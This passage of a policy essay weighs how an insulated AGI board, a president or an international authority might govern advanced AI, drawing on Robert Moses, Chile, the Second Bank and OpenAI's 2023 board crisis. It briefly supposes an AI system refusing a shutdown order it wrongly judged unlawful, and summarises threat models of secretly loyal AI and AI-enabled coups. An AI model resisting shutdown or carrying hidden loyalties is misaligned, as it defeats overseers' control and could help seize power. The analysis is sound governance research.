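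Suppose Congress orders the operating board to hand its system to another department, and the board refuses. The Treasury freezes the board's accounts, but the system is already earning money from customers abroad. The engineers stop work, but the system keeps running without them. Federal marshals cut the power to the main data centre, then learn that copies are running in three other countries.

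The third step is the most doubtful. An AI system needs electricity, chips and repairs, which people still supply. Marshals would win easily if they arrived before anyone had copied the system. At least four of the seven board members would also have to defy the law together, unless one of them had sole control of the system.

But the board could become impossible to remove even if it never defied anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased systems, describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on advanced AI for critical operations. If the operating board's system ran air defence and paid out pensions, Congress could keep every legal power to close the board and never dare to use it. This seems more likely than open defiance because nobody has to break the law.

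The licensing board, which could not enforce its own orders, is much less of a threat.

### Would a president be any safer?

Taking the system away from the board means giving it to someone else, and an elected leader could misuse it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments rely on soldiers and police who can refuse orders and come from the population they would have to suppress. Automation weakens both restraints. Even a dictator normally needs a coalition of supporters to run the state, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that one with completely loyal AI systems and an army of drones would not.

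Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that heads of government, military officers or the leaders of AI projects could use AI to seize power, and they describe three ways this could happen.

The first is AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that take orders from the president personally, and justify each replacement as a way to save money. The operating board could do this less easily, because its system would presumably obey a majority of members who had different appointers and might distrust one another, although whoever controlled the passwords might not need a majority.

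A second risk is secret loyalty. Someone with access to a system's training could make it appear to serve the law while it waited for a chance to serve a particular person. If that system then helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. The culprit could be a board member, an ally of the president, or an engineer whom neither the board nor the president suspected. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that company executives may also face unprecedented temptation to do this if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead. Leaving the most capable system with the company that made it therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

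The third mechanism is exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as finding weaknesses in military networks or planning a campaign in more detail than any human staff could. The operating board would have this access by design, and a president who controlled the board would have it too, along with command of the armed forces.

Elected leaders also have a worse record of seizing power than regulators do. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who had won office two years earlier, closed Congress with the army's support. It is hard to find a regulator that has overthrown a government. A president can claim to have the voters' support, whereas seven commissioners whom most people could not name would struggle to rally the public. But no regulator has had a tool like the operating board's, so the past behaviour of regulators offers only limited reassurance about the board.

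### How Robert Moses outlasted his mayors

Robert Moses ran for office once, for governor of New York in 1934, and lost badly. That year he also took charge of the Triborough Bridge Authority, which he ran until 1968. The authority collected tolls on bridges and later tunnels in New York City, and sold bonds backed by future tolls.

The authority could outlast the apparent legal limit on its life by continuing to borrow. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 552* gives the present wording, under which the authority lasts five years "and thereafter until all its liabilities have been met". Moses used the tolls to finance more projects instead of letting them pay off the debt and end the authority.

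The bonds also protected the authority from later legislatures. In *Agreement of the state*, a law published by the New York State Senate, the state promises bondholders that it will not limit the authority's right to set tolls and run its crossings until they have been repaid. It also promises to keep out competing crossings. The US Constitution restricts a state's power to break its contracts, and the Supreme Court enforced that restriction in 1977 against New Jersey, which had repealed a promise to bondholders of the Port Authority, a similar body. The essayist Zack Friedman recounts that the bond contracts were an obstacle when Mayor John Lindsay wanted to subsidise public transport from Triborough's tolls.

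Contracts were only part of Moses's protection. *The Power Broker* (Caro, 1974) reports that the authority spent about $1 million a year on legal fees, insurance commissions and public relations, and that much of this money went to politically useful people. Its records were closed, so few outsiders could challenge Moses's claim to be above politics. Banks, unions and contractors wanted his projects to continue. According to Caro, when Mayor Robert Wagner took office and Moses pushed an appointment form across his desk, Wagner had no real choice but to sign it.

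Moses lost the authority in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged it into a new regional transport agency. Chase Manhattan Bank, the bondholders' trustee, had sued to protect their contracts, but the governor's brother David ran the bank, and it agreed to settle. Elected officials could remove Moses, but it took them 34 years and the help of an unusual family connection.

Caro admits that New York had trouble building large public works both before and after Moses, which is roughly what defenders of insulation would expect. He also estimates that Moses's highways forced 250,000 people from their homes. Those people could not vote against Moses, and their elected officials had little control over him.

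This case is relevant to both the licensing board and the operating board. If a licensing board could borrow against its future fees, its lenders would have a reason to oppose its abolition. Congress could break a promise to them more easily than New York could, because the Contracts Clause restrains only the states, but the federal government might owe damages. Forbidding the board to borrow would be simpler. That ban would do less to contain an operating board, because every hospital that signed a ten-year contract to use its system would, like Triborough's bondholders, have a reason to oppose its abolition.

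### Chile's elected government and its unelected senators

Chile's military dictatorship wrote a constitution that kept some powers from later elected governments. When Patricio Aylwin became president in March 1990, General Augusto Pinochet, the dictator he replaced, stayed on as head of the army, and Aylwin could not dismiss him. Aylwin's coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the Senate also had nine appointed members, so the opposition could command 25 of the 47 votes if all nine sided with it. A law also gave the armed forces their own income, a tenth of the state copper company's export earnings.

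In May 1993, while Aylwin was abroad, soldiers in combat gear gathered near the presidential palace. The authorities had reopened an inquiry into army payments to Pinochet's son. The soldiers left without fighting, and the government dropped the case in 1995.

Pinochet kept his command until 1998. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats or let presidents dismiss military commanders again until 2005. The right-wing parties that had benefited from the appointed senators agreed partly because they could no longer rely on those senators' votes.

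An American board would differ from Chile's generals because an elected Congress would have created it and it would have no soldiers. Chile is more useful as a guide to how entrenched powers end. Reformers there had to win votes from the people who benefited from those powers, and they waited until the benefit had shrunk. If one party liked the AGI board's decisions, its senators could block a repeal for as long as that remained true. The episode outside the palace is closer to the position of a board in operation, because the army could frighten the government without using its weapons or claiming any legal right to interfere. A board with the most capable AI system might frighten a congressional inquiry in the same way.

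### OpenAI's five days without Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do this without the investors' approval. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. By 22 November Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

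The directors had formal control, but Altman had the support of the employees and of the company that supplied the money and computers. Congress could be in the directors' position if it dismissed the head of an AGI authority whose engineers were loyal to her. The directors also said very little about their reasons, so employees had no particular cause to side with them.

Anyone who thinks the directors were right will see the outcome as a failure of oversight, while others can reply that the employees stopped four unaccountable people from wrecking a successful company. Either way, the outcome depended on OpenAI needing its employees.

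If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the employees' threat would have mattered much less. The dismissal would probably have held if the directors had controlled the systems, and Altman could have ignored it if he had controlled them. Automation therefore helps whoever has practical control of the systems, whether or not they have a legal right to it.

### Which failure is likelier, and which could be undone?

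Small yearly risks add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an irreversible seizure of power is 1% each year under a president's control and 0.5% under a board's. If these risks stay the same every year, the chance of at least one seizure over twenty years is about 18% under the president (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 10% under the board (1 − 0.995²⁰).

But those yearly figures combine how often someone seizes power with how often the country fails to recover. The next figures, also invented, separate the two.

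| Who controls the system | Yearly chance of a seizure | Share never reversed | Yearly chance of an irreversible seizure | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, first guess | 4% | 1 in 4 | 1% | 18% |
| Board, first guess | 1% | 1 in 2 | 0.5% | 10% |
| President, second guess | 4% | 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Board, second guess | 1% | All | 1% | 18% |

In both guesses, a president is four times as likely as a board to seize power. In the second, the board is still the more dangerous choice because the country usually recovers from a president's seizure and never from a board's. Someone might believe the second guess because presidents grow old, have rivals in their own party and must hold or cancel elections in public view, while a board can replace its members one at a time and continue indefinitely. But a president with loyal AI systems and an army might be harder to remove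 than a board.

The comparison also leaves out the remaining risk from the president, who could still send troops to take the system from the board. If the board's own risk is 0.5% a year and the remaining risk from the president is 0.6%, the total is about 1.1%, slightly worse than leaving the president in charge. So the case for a board depends on how much it would reduce the danger from the president, as well as on how trustworthy the board would be.

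Nobody has measured how likely each arrangement is to end in tyranny. Past coups offer some evidence about presidents and generals, but they all needed human helpers, and AGI might remove that need. There is even less evidence about boards. Anyone who confidently prefers one arrangement as the safer one is relying on judgement about people and institutions, and should say so.

### Can a better design keep the board removable?

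Defenders of an AGI authority have four main suggestions. They can be combined, and each would make a seizure harder.

One safeguard is to have one body run the system and give another the power to shut it down. The second body would have its own engineers and physical control over the electricity supply, so the operators could not ignore a shutdown order they disagreed with. But it would hesitate to shut the system down if hospitals or air defence depended on it, and it could use the threat of a shutdown to extract favours. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the heads of both bodies, so the separation would do little to restrain a president.

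**The board could be required to get consent from several institutions.** Moses needed federal approval for a bridge between Brooklyn and Manhattan, and in 1939 the War Department refused it. The official reason was that enemy bombers could knock the bridge down and block the route to a naval shipyard. Moses had to accept a tunnel instead. Roosevelt, an old enemy of his, was behind the refusal and had earlier failed to force him out, which suggests that withholding consent can be easier than removing someone.

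For the most dangerous uses of the system, the law might require approval from the board, the president and a judge. If each had a 10% chance of approving an unlawful use, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.1%. But if each also had a 10% chance of refusing a lawful and urgent use, they would block 27% of such uses. Their decisions would not be fully independent if the president had appointed the board members and the judge. Congress could not give itself a fourth vote, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto executive decisions except by passing a law. Requiring approval would also restrain only people who cannot access the system without it.

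If the board's powers lapsed after six years unless Congress renewed them, inaction would end the board instead of preserving it. Legal drafting defeated a similar rule at Triborough, so the date would have to be absolute, and the law would have to ban the board from taking on debts or contracts that ran past it. Even then, Congress would be under pressure to renew a board whose system the country relied on, and a board that operated the system and was strong enough to defy abolition could also defy an expiry date. The law would also have to name an official to take custody of the system if the board closed, and whoever held that office at the time would gain control of the most capable AI in existence.

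**AI systems could be built to refuse unlawful orders.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups and outside experts to check the systems for secret loyalties. Such refusals would restore something like the restraint that soldiers and officials now provide. They would apply equally to a president, a board and a company executive, and unlike the other designs, they would not depend on anyone noticing the plot.

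It does depend on the system being able to tell which orders are lawful, and sometimes the courts have not yet decided. In Lisa Cook's case, an AI system that took instructions from the Fed's governors would have had to choose between the president's dismissal letter and a judge's order keeping her in office, months before the Supreme Court ruled. Leaders can also take power through a series of lawful steps, such as appointing loyal judges and postponing inconvenient inquiries, none of which a system would recognise as a coup.

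Someone also has to write the rules for refusal and be able to correct them. If the board can change them on its own, a majority of its members can remove the protection before misusing the system. If nobody can change them, any mistake becomes permanent, and a system that wrongly judged a shutdown order unlawful would refuse to shut down.

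## Would insulation provoke a backlash that destroys it?

An AGI authority could also fail because it was too easy to destroy. Some democrats predict that insulation would bring this about:

1. People disagree deeply about a policy, such as how much danger from AGI to accept.
2. The law gives the decision to experts whom voters cannot remove.
3. People who dislike the policy cannot change it by voting, so they turn against the institution.
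4. A politician wins office by promising to break it, and the safety rules go with it.

If this is right, insulation would make AI policy less stable than leaving it to a cabinet secretary.

### Two complaints about political parties

The theory behind this prediction starts with how parties work in an ordinary democracy. They offer rival programmes, voters choose between them, and the losers try again at the next election. *Will vs. Reason* (Caramani, 2017) describes two opposite complaints about this system. Populists think parties have lost touch with the people and should do what the people want. Technocrats, who want experts to govern, think parties chase votes and neglect the long term.

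Populists and technocrats both believe that a society has a single common interest, which populists would discover through the will of the people and technocrats through expert reasoning. On either view an opposition party has little purpose, since anyone who disagrees is either an enemy of the people or ignorant. Caramani adds that agencies, courts and international bodies give populists "fertile soil", because citizens feel distant from decisions that are complicated and hard to see.

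In *Populism and Technocracy*, Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti also argue that populism and technocracy complement each other. Populists and technocrats both reject the idea that winning a fair contest between parties makes a policy legitimate. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti quote the writer Mark Leonard, who claimed in 2011 that the European Union's success as a bureaucratic project had fuelled a populist backlash in its member countries. A leader can also combine the two approaches. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of their later work, Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron claimed both to understand the popular will and to know how to carry it out efficiently. A populist president might therefore keep an AGI board and fill it with experts who agreed with him.

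Caramani describes pure types, and his technocrats choose society's goals as well as the means. His theory therefore applies best to a board told only to keep AGI "reasonably safe". That board would have to decide what "reasonably safe" means, and people who disagreed with its decision could not reopen the question in an election.

### How Andrew Jackson ended a central bank

The best early case is the Second Bank of the United States, whose private shareholders chose most of its directors. Its charter ran until 1836, but its supporters asked Congress for a renewal in January 1832, an election year. Nicholas Biddle, who headed the bank, and Senator Henry Clay, who was running against President Andrew Jackson, expected the early request to put Jackson in a difficult position. Congress passed the renewal and Jackson vetoed it.

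In his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, Jackson argued that legislators could use their own discretion but "may not limit the discretion of their successors". That argument would apply to any entrenched authority. In 1816 Congress had promised not to charter a rival bank for twenty years, and the new bill extended that promise for fifteen more. Jackson said he would have accepted a differently organised national bank if anyone had asked him to design one, and that a newly elected Congress would bring "the verdict of public opinion".

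Much of Jackson's message, though, was about money. He calculated that the bank's monopoly was worth $17 million and that Congress was selling it for $3 million, payable over fifteen years. Foreigners owned more than a quarter of the privately held stock, and a few hundred Americans, mostly rich, owned the rest.

Jackson won the election easily and took the result as support for his veto. His win is weak evidence of a popular revolt, since his share of the vote was about 54%, slightly less than in 1828. He then decided to move the government's deposits to state banks. By law only the Treasury secretary could do this, and when William Duane refused, Jackson dismissed him and appointed someone who agreed. The bank's directors had kept their independence, but this did not protect the deposits because Jackson could dismiss the official who controlled them.

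Biddle fought back by cutting credit and calling in loans, hoping the public would blame Jackson. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* explains that this helped confirm Jackson's claim that the bank served the wealthy. The House voted against renewal in April 1834, the bank's allies lost badly in that year's elections, and the charter lapsed in 1836. An AGI board that froze every licence in response to a hostile president would be making the same mistake as Biddle.

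The episode only partly supports the backlash prediction. Hill thinks the bank was too far outside the control of Congress, the president and voters, which fits the prediction. But Jackson also distrusted paper money and banks in general, and he could attack the bank for its favours to the rich. That objection would apply to an AI regulator that the companies paid for and helped to run, but not to a board with no shareholders.

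The bank's charter was also due to expire, so Jackson needed only enough votes to sustain a veto. If an AGI board's powers lapsed every six years, as a safeguard against entrenchment, a hostile president and 34 senators could end them by blocking the renewal. Without an expiry date, the same president would need majorities in both houses to abolish the board. Even if each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, the board would have only about a 51% chance of surviving three. Congress made the Federal Reserve's charter indefinite in 1927, according to the Richmond Fed.

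### What populists do to central banks today

Modern leaders rarely repeat Jackson's method. In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, Gavin and Manger (2023) used machine learning to look for political pressure on central banks in more than 9,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit. Populist governments were more likely than others to attack the central bank in public, and only their attacks were associated with lower interest rates and rising inflation. The most populist governments could get rates cut by about 0.3 percentage points, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*.

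Changes to the banks' legal status, by contrast, were uncommon. Gavin and Manger explain this with a model that political scientists developed for crises between countries. A public fight with the central bank is risky for a government because investors may sell its bonds. A leader who starts one anyway shows that he is willing to accept the risk, so the bank often gives way and the law stays as it was. An AGI board might likewise give way and approve a doubtful AI model because its chair feared what the president would do next. The board would still exist, and voters would have trouble telling that anything had changed.

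Other researchers agree that the pressure exists but disagree about how much it matters. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) compares 32 central banks between 2010 and 2019 and reports that political pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders. In *Populism and Central Bank Independence*, Thies (2022) looked at legal independence and how often governors were replaced, and concluded that populism in its present form is not a direct threat, though left-wing populists may weaken the law somewhat. These results are compatible, because a governor who cuts rates under presidential pressure can keep both her job and her legal independence.

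When governments replace a central bank governor for political reasons, the effects are larger. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) uses news reports to classify 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 as political or not. After a political change, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a time. If the new governor also held unorthodox views, long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point within two years.

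The faster growth is bad news for an AGI board because it means a leader who takes over an independent body may be rewarded before anyone sees the harm. Weakening a safety board could bring new products and higher share prices within months, while the added risk of catastrophe might stay hidden for years.

But the same study counts against the idea that insulation generally provokes a backlash that destroys it. Most of the advanced economies had no political changes of governor, while in four emerging economies at least three-quarters of the changes were political. Both groups include independent central banks, so insulation alone cannot explain the difference.

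The United States may be leaving the quieter group. President Trump spent 2025 pressing the Federal Reserve to cut rates faster, and The Economist's *Central bank independence at risk* dates an escalation to 11 January 2026, when Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the bank. The data from Bolhuis and colleagues end too early to include any of this. Bolhuis and colleagues mention two earlier studies of the Fed, one based on Richard Nixon's pressure on its chair and the other on Trump's tweets, but note that both had to rely on indirect signs of pressure.

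None of this research tests the third step of the prediction, that people turn on an institution because they cannot vote on its policy. Nearly every central bank is now legally independent, so there are few politically controlled ones for comparison. Trump attacked the Fed because he wanted lower interest rates. He might have been just as angry with a Treasury secretary who kept rates high, even though he could have replaced the secretary immediately.

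### Do voters dislike being governed by experts?

Many people seem to like the idea. In a 1998 survey analysed in John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's book *Stealth Democracy*, just under a third of Americans agreed that government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions. About as many said the same of successful business people, so some respondents may have wanted anyone other than politicians to decide.

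In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Caramani sorted citizens of nine European democracies by their trust in expertise, their elitism and their dislike of politics. Technocratic attitudes were widespread and differed from populist ones, although the two overlapped. The overlap makes sense if both groups resent parties. It also suggests that support for experts could be fragile, because people who want a board mainly to keep politicians out may abandon it once it starts to look political.

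Surveys about experts in general also don't show how people react when an expert body refuses them something they want. Central banks do this whenever they raise rates, and the licensing board would do it whenever it refused to license a popular product. If the board held back a model that doctors hoped would speed up cancer research, patients who had told a pollster that they trusted experts might support a president who promised to overrule the board.

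### What Americans are angry about in 2026

Most of the anger over AI is now directed at companies. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and gained six governorships. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many candidates, both winners and losers, had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance.

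That poll question combines two complaints. Someone whose electricity bill has risen since a data centre opened nearby may have no view on whether AI could escape human control. A licensing board that regulates models would not help her, because it would have no say over power prices or building permits. She might still blame it if it was the best-known AI agency in Washington and her bill kept rising.

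But her anger could easily turn into support for a powerful regulator, since it isn't directed at regulators. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence from the first day of the new Congress, according to The Standard. She supports the Sanders and Casar bill, which would give sweeping powers to a cabinet secretary. Lau and colleagues also describe a business group's plan to let the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models. These proposals would make the regulator strong but don't protect it from the president.

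In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly. The survey predates the events of 2026. An independent board might appeal to people who trust neither the government nor companies, but only if they saw it as separate from both. That would be difficult when the president chose its members and many of its engineers came from the industry.

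Trump has already shown how a politician could exploit that suspicion. WLRN reports that when the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The remark invites people to think that the companies must want something else. A president could say the same about a board the companies had supported, much as Jackson accused the bank's friends in Congress of making "the rich richer".

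If voters keep their present views, a backlash would probably start with complaints that the board was too lenient. The president might attack it for being too strict. The board could then lose its defenders in both parties, even though the two sides wanted opposite changes.

### Can a board avoid making enemies?

Defenders of insulation often recommend a narrow mandate. A second paper called *Populism and central bank independence* links the recent challenge to central banks partly to the wider duties they took on after the financial crisis. Lending to particular markets, for example, creates clearer winners and losers than an ordinary change in interest rates. An AGI board that only measured models against a fixed threshold would disappoint fewer people than one that also decided who could use them.

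But presidents have attacked the Fed over interest rates, which are central to its job. A narrow mandate gives principled critics less to object to, though it does little to discourage a leader who wants a different decision.

Another suggested protection against backlash is visible results. Under Biddle, the Second Bank helped stabilise the economy, and Hill writes that hostility toward it faded, but about nine years of good management did not save its charter from the veto. An AGI board would find it even harder to win gratitude, because its main achievement would be preventing a disaster that the public never sees. It could disclose the dangerous faults it had made companies repair, but the public would have to take its word that the faults mattered.

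Central banks also have allies that an AGI board would lack. Gavin and Manger found that pressure from financial markets can deter a populist government, because investors who fear inflation immediately demand higher interest. Investors in AI companies, however, might welcome a weaker safety board. The board would need other defenders with something to lose, such as hospitals and insurers that relied on its licences.

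The most direct response to the complaint about exclusion is to let the public take part before Congress grants the powers. Jackson wanted the country to argue about the bank and then elect a Congress to decide. Congress could do something similar by passing the board's statute in 2027, holding public hearings and a citizens' assembly on the risk limit, and giving the board its powers only if the Congress elected in 2028 voted for them again. People who lost would at least have had a chance to win. Frontier AI would keep advancing for about two years without a board, though a secretary could use the same powers in the meantime.

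Voters in 2040 may feel no loyalty to a decision made in 2029, even if the public took part in it. Congress could limit the damage from a later backlash by writing the safety thresholds into the statute and naming a department to enforce them if the board closed. A president who campaigned against unelected experts could then abolish the board without abolishing the thresholds, and would have to make a separate case for removing them.

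## What do international bodies teach about a world AGI authority?

American safety thresholds would do little to stop companies elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Some people therefore want an AGI authority with power over many countries. Critics of international bodies often complain of a democratic deficit, meaning that the public has too little control over a body that makes binding decisions. Americans who disliked the licensing board could elect a Congress to abolish it. To change a world authority, they would also have to persuade governments they had no part in electing.

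### Who would run it?

Calls for international oversight of AI multiplied in 2026. In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In October, about 400 scientists asked for a body that would set containment standards and keep a register of security incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), which he wanted within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

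A week later the heads of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check compliance.

On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to license or halt a model.

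Three other proposals set out in some detail who would hold power.

| | US–China coalition | International Superintelligence Agency | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Stop large training runs | Stop large training runs | Build AGI |
| Who directs it | The US and China, each with a veto | A council of 15 countries | Investing countries, with 52% of votes for the US |
| Who appoints and dismisses its head | The US and China together | Two-thirds of the council | Not specified |

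Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life, proposed the coalition. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Frontier Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Since council decisions need both countries' agreement, either country could presumably stop the other from dismissing the director-general. But the other could veto any decision by the director-general's staff.

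*Article III* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes an agency with a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and a conference of all member countries would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. No country would have a veto. If all fifteen voted, the ten elected members could dismiss the director-general even if all five permanent members objected.

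Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The proposed project resembles the operating board because it would control the system itself. Nine rich democracies would found it. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but deploying a model or choosing its values would require two-thirds of the votes and, according to the paper's main text, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

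The draft treaty at the end leaves out the founders' separate approval, which could let the United States make the major decisions alone as well. Companies and other non-founders could buy 23% of the shares, but companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which would be enough for those decisions.

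### The quarrel over the veto

Governments argued about similar choices in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

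The Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb and expected to be outvoted. It wanted existing bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto. The commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

The International Superintelligence Agency goes further than Baruch by removing the veto altogether. A simple majority could send inspectors into an American data centre over American objections, so it is hard to imagine two-thirds of the Senate approving the treaty. Scher and colleagues keep the veto to make it easier for both powers to join. But the council could then not act against either of them, and each would have to enforce the agreement against the other on its own.

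### Can national governments supply the control?

Scholars of the European Union have debated for decades whether bodies shielded from elected control can be legitimate. Giandomenico Majone thought that majorities should decide redistribution, but that the EU mainly regulated markets. He argued that its regulators needed expertise and good procedure, such as published reasons and review by courts. In his view, putting them under the control of a party majority would destroy the credibility they were created to provide.

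In 2002 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defended the EU on different grounds. Elected national governments have to agree to the EU's major steps, and most of its laws also need approval from an elected European Parliament. The EU has no army and spends only about 1% of its members' income. It mostly does things that national democracies also leave to unelected officials, such as central banking, and that few voters care much about.

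Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that EU policies do create winners and losers. They also argued that a policy can match public opinion without being democratic, since a kind dictator might choose the same one. People work out what they want partly by hearing rival leaders argue. But European elections are mostly about national politics, and voters cannot replace one EU government with another. Without a real contest, nobody can be sure that policy follows the public's wishes or will keep doing so.

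Follesdal and Hix's argument fits an AGI authority better than Moravcsik's does. Moravcsik's defence of the EU relies on the EU being fairly weak and its work fairly dull, and neither would be true of a body that could stop the world's most valuable technology.

Suppose an American presidential candidate promises to raise the training limit so that companies can build better medical models, and wins. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, she could set a stricter limit at home but would need China's consent for a looser one. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this kind of problem a joint-decision trap, in which a policy can remain in force after losing the support that created it because every government has to agree to a change.

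Scharpf also distinguished legitimacy that comes from participation from legitimacy that comes from results. Supporters of a world authority would have to rely heavily on results, because participation would be so indirect. But, as with the licensing board, voters would learn little about how well the authority worked from a decade without incidents.

### A lower standard than democracy

Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, doubted in 1999 that international bodies could be democratic. Citizens already have little control over their own country's foreign policy, and they would have even less over officials who bargain with many governments at once. Under the Intelsat plan, for example, if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% of the votes equally, the Dutch government would have less than 2%, and each Dutch voter would have a tiny influence on how it used them. Dahl accepted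 that a country may still have good reasons to join such a body, but he wanted people to weigh the loss of democracy against them.

In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard that an international body could meet without being democratic. It requires the continuing consent of democratic states, minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit, institutional integrity and openness to challenge. Scher and colleagues' proposal would have difficulty meeting several of these requirements.

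Democratic countries could consent by signing, but only one democracy would sit on the original council. A Canadian university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need permission from a Chinese inspector, and Canada would have no vote on the inspector's instructions. If Canadians came to resent this, their government might remain a member more out of fear of the alternatives than out of consent.

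Minimal moral acceptability means the body does not persistently violate basic human rights. A limit on training doesn't violate those rights by itself. Enforcing the limit is riskier, because intelligence services would look for hidden chips and inspectors would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some routes to authoritarianism, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. The plan could probably meet this standard if the treaty limited surveillance to chips and laboratories.

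Whether the plan offers a comparative benefit depends on how dangerous AGI is. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of extinction. If the treaty halved that risk, it would be worth an enormous sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 would see mostly the treaty's harms, which could include decades without better medical models.

An institution has integrity if it follows its own rules and pursues its stated aims, which is hard to judge before the institution exists. One temptation would be to use inspections to steal trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but it requires the authority to share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments.

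The plan does worst on openness. Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to have enough information to challenge an institution's decisions and even its goals. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence, so an independent scientist who suspected that the limits were too strict or too loose might be unable to run the experiment that would prove it. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the authority would decide who got them.

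### The European Central Bank's independence

The European Central Bank (ECB) shows how much control governments can give up over an international body. Treaties establish both its mandate and its independence, and they forbid it to take instructions from any government. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of its executive board, and only at the bank's own request.

During the euro crisis the ECB influenced much more than interest rates. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, warned Ireland's finance minister that emergency lending to Irish banks depended on the government requesting a bailout, and the government requested one within days. In August 2011 Trichet and his successor, Mario Draghi, sent Italy's prime minister a list of reforms, including changes to pensions and employment law. The bank then started buying Italian government bonds. These were choices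 about who should bear the cost of the crisis, and Italian voters could not remove the people pressing for them.

But the bank also calmed the bond markets, which elected leaders had failed to do. In July 2012 Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs fell sharply, and the bank never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced to back up the promise. Judged by results, this is one of the best arguments for insulation. Scharpf did not think results were enough, and had already argued in 2011 that the management of the crisis was pre-empting democracy in the debtor countries.

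On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court challenged a later bond programme, under which the euro area's central banks had bought about €2 trillion of government debt. By seven votes to one, the judges ruled that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's effects on groups such as savers and tenants. They refused to follow the EU court's judgment approving the programme, and ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB explained itself. The ECB let the German central bank pass on internal documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

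The case suggests that a national court can make even a heavily protected body explain itself, but copying this for AGI would be dangerous. Other central banks can buy more bonds if one stops, but if one country's court released its companies from a training limit, a single model trained beyond it could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

### Inspectors who cannot punish

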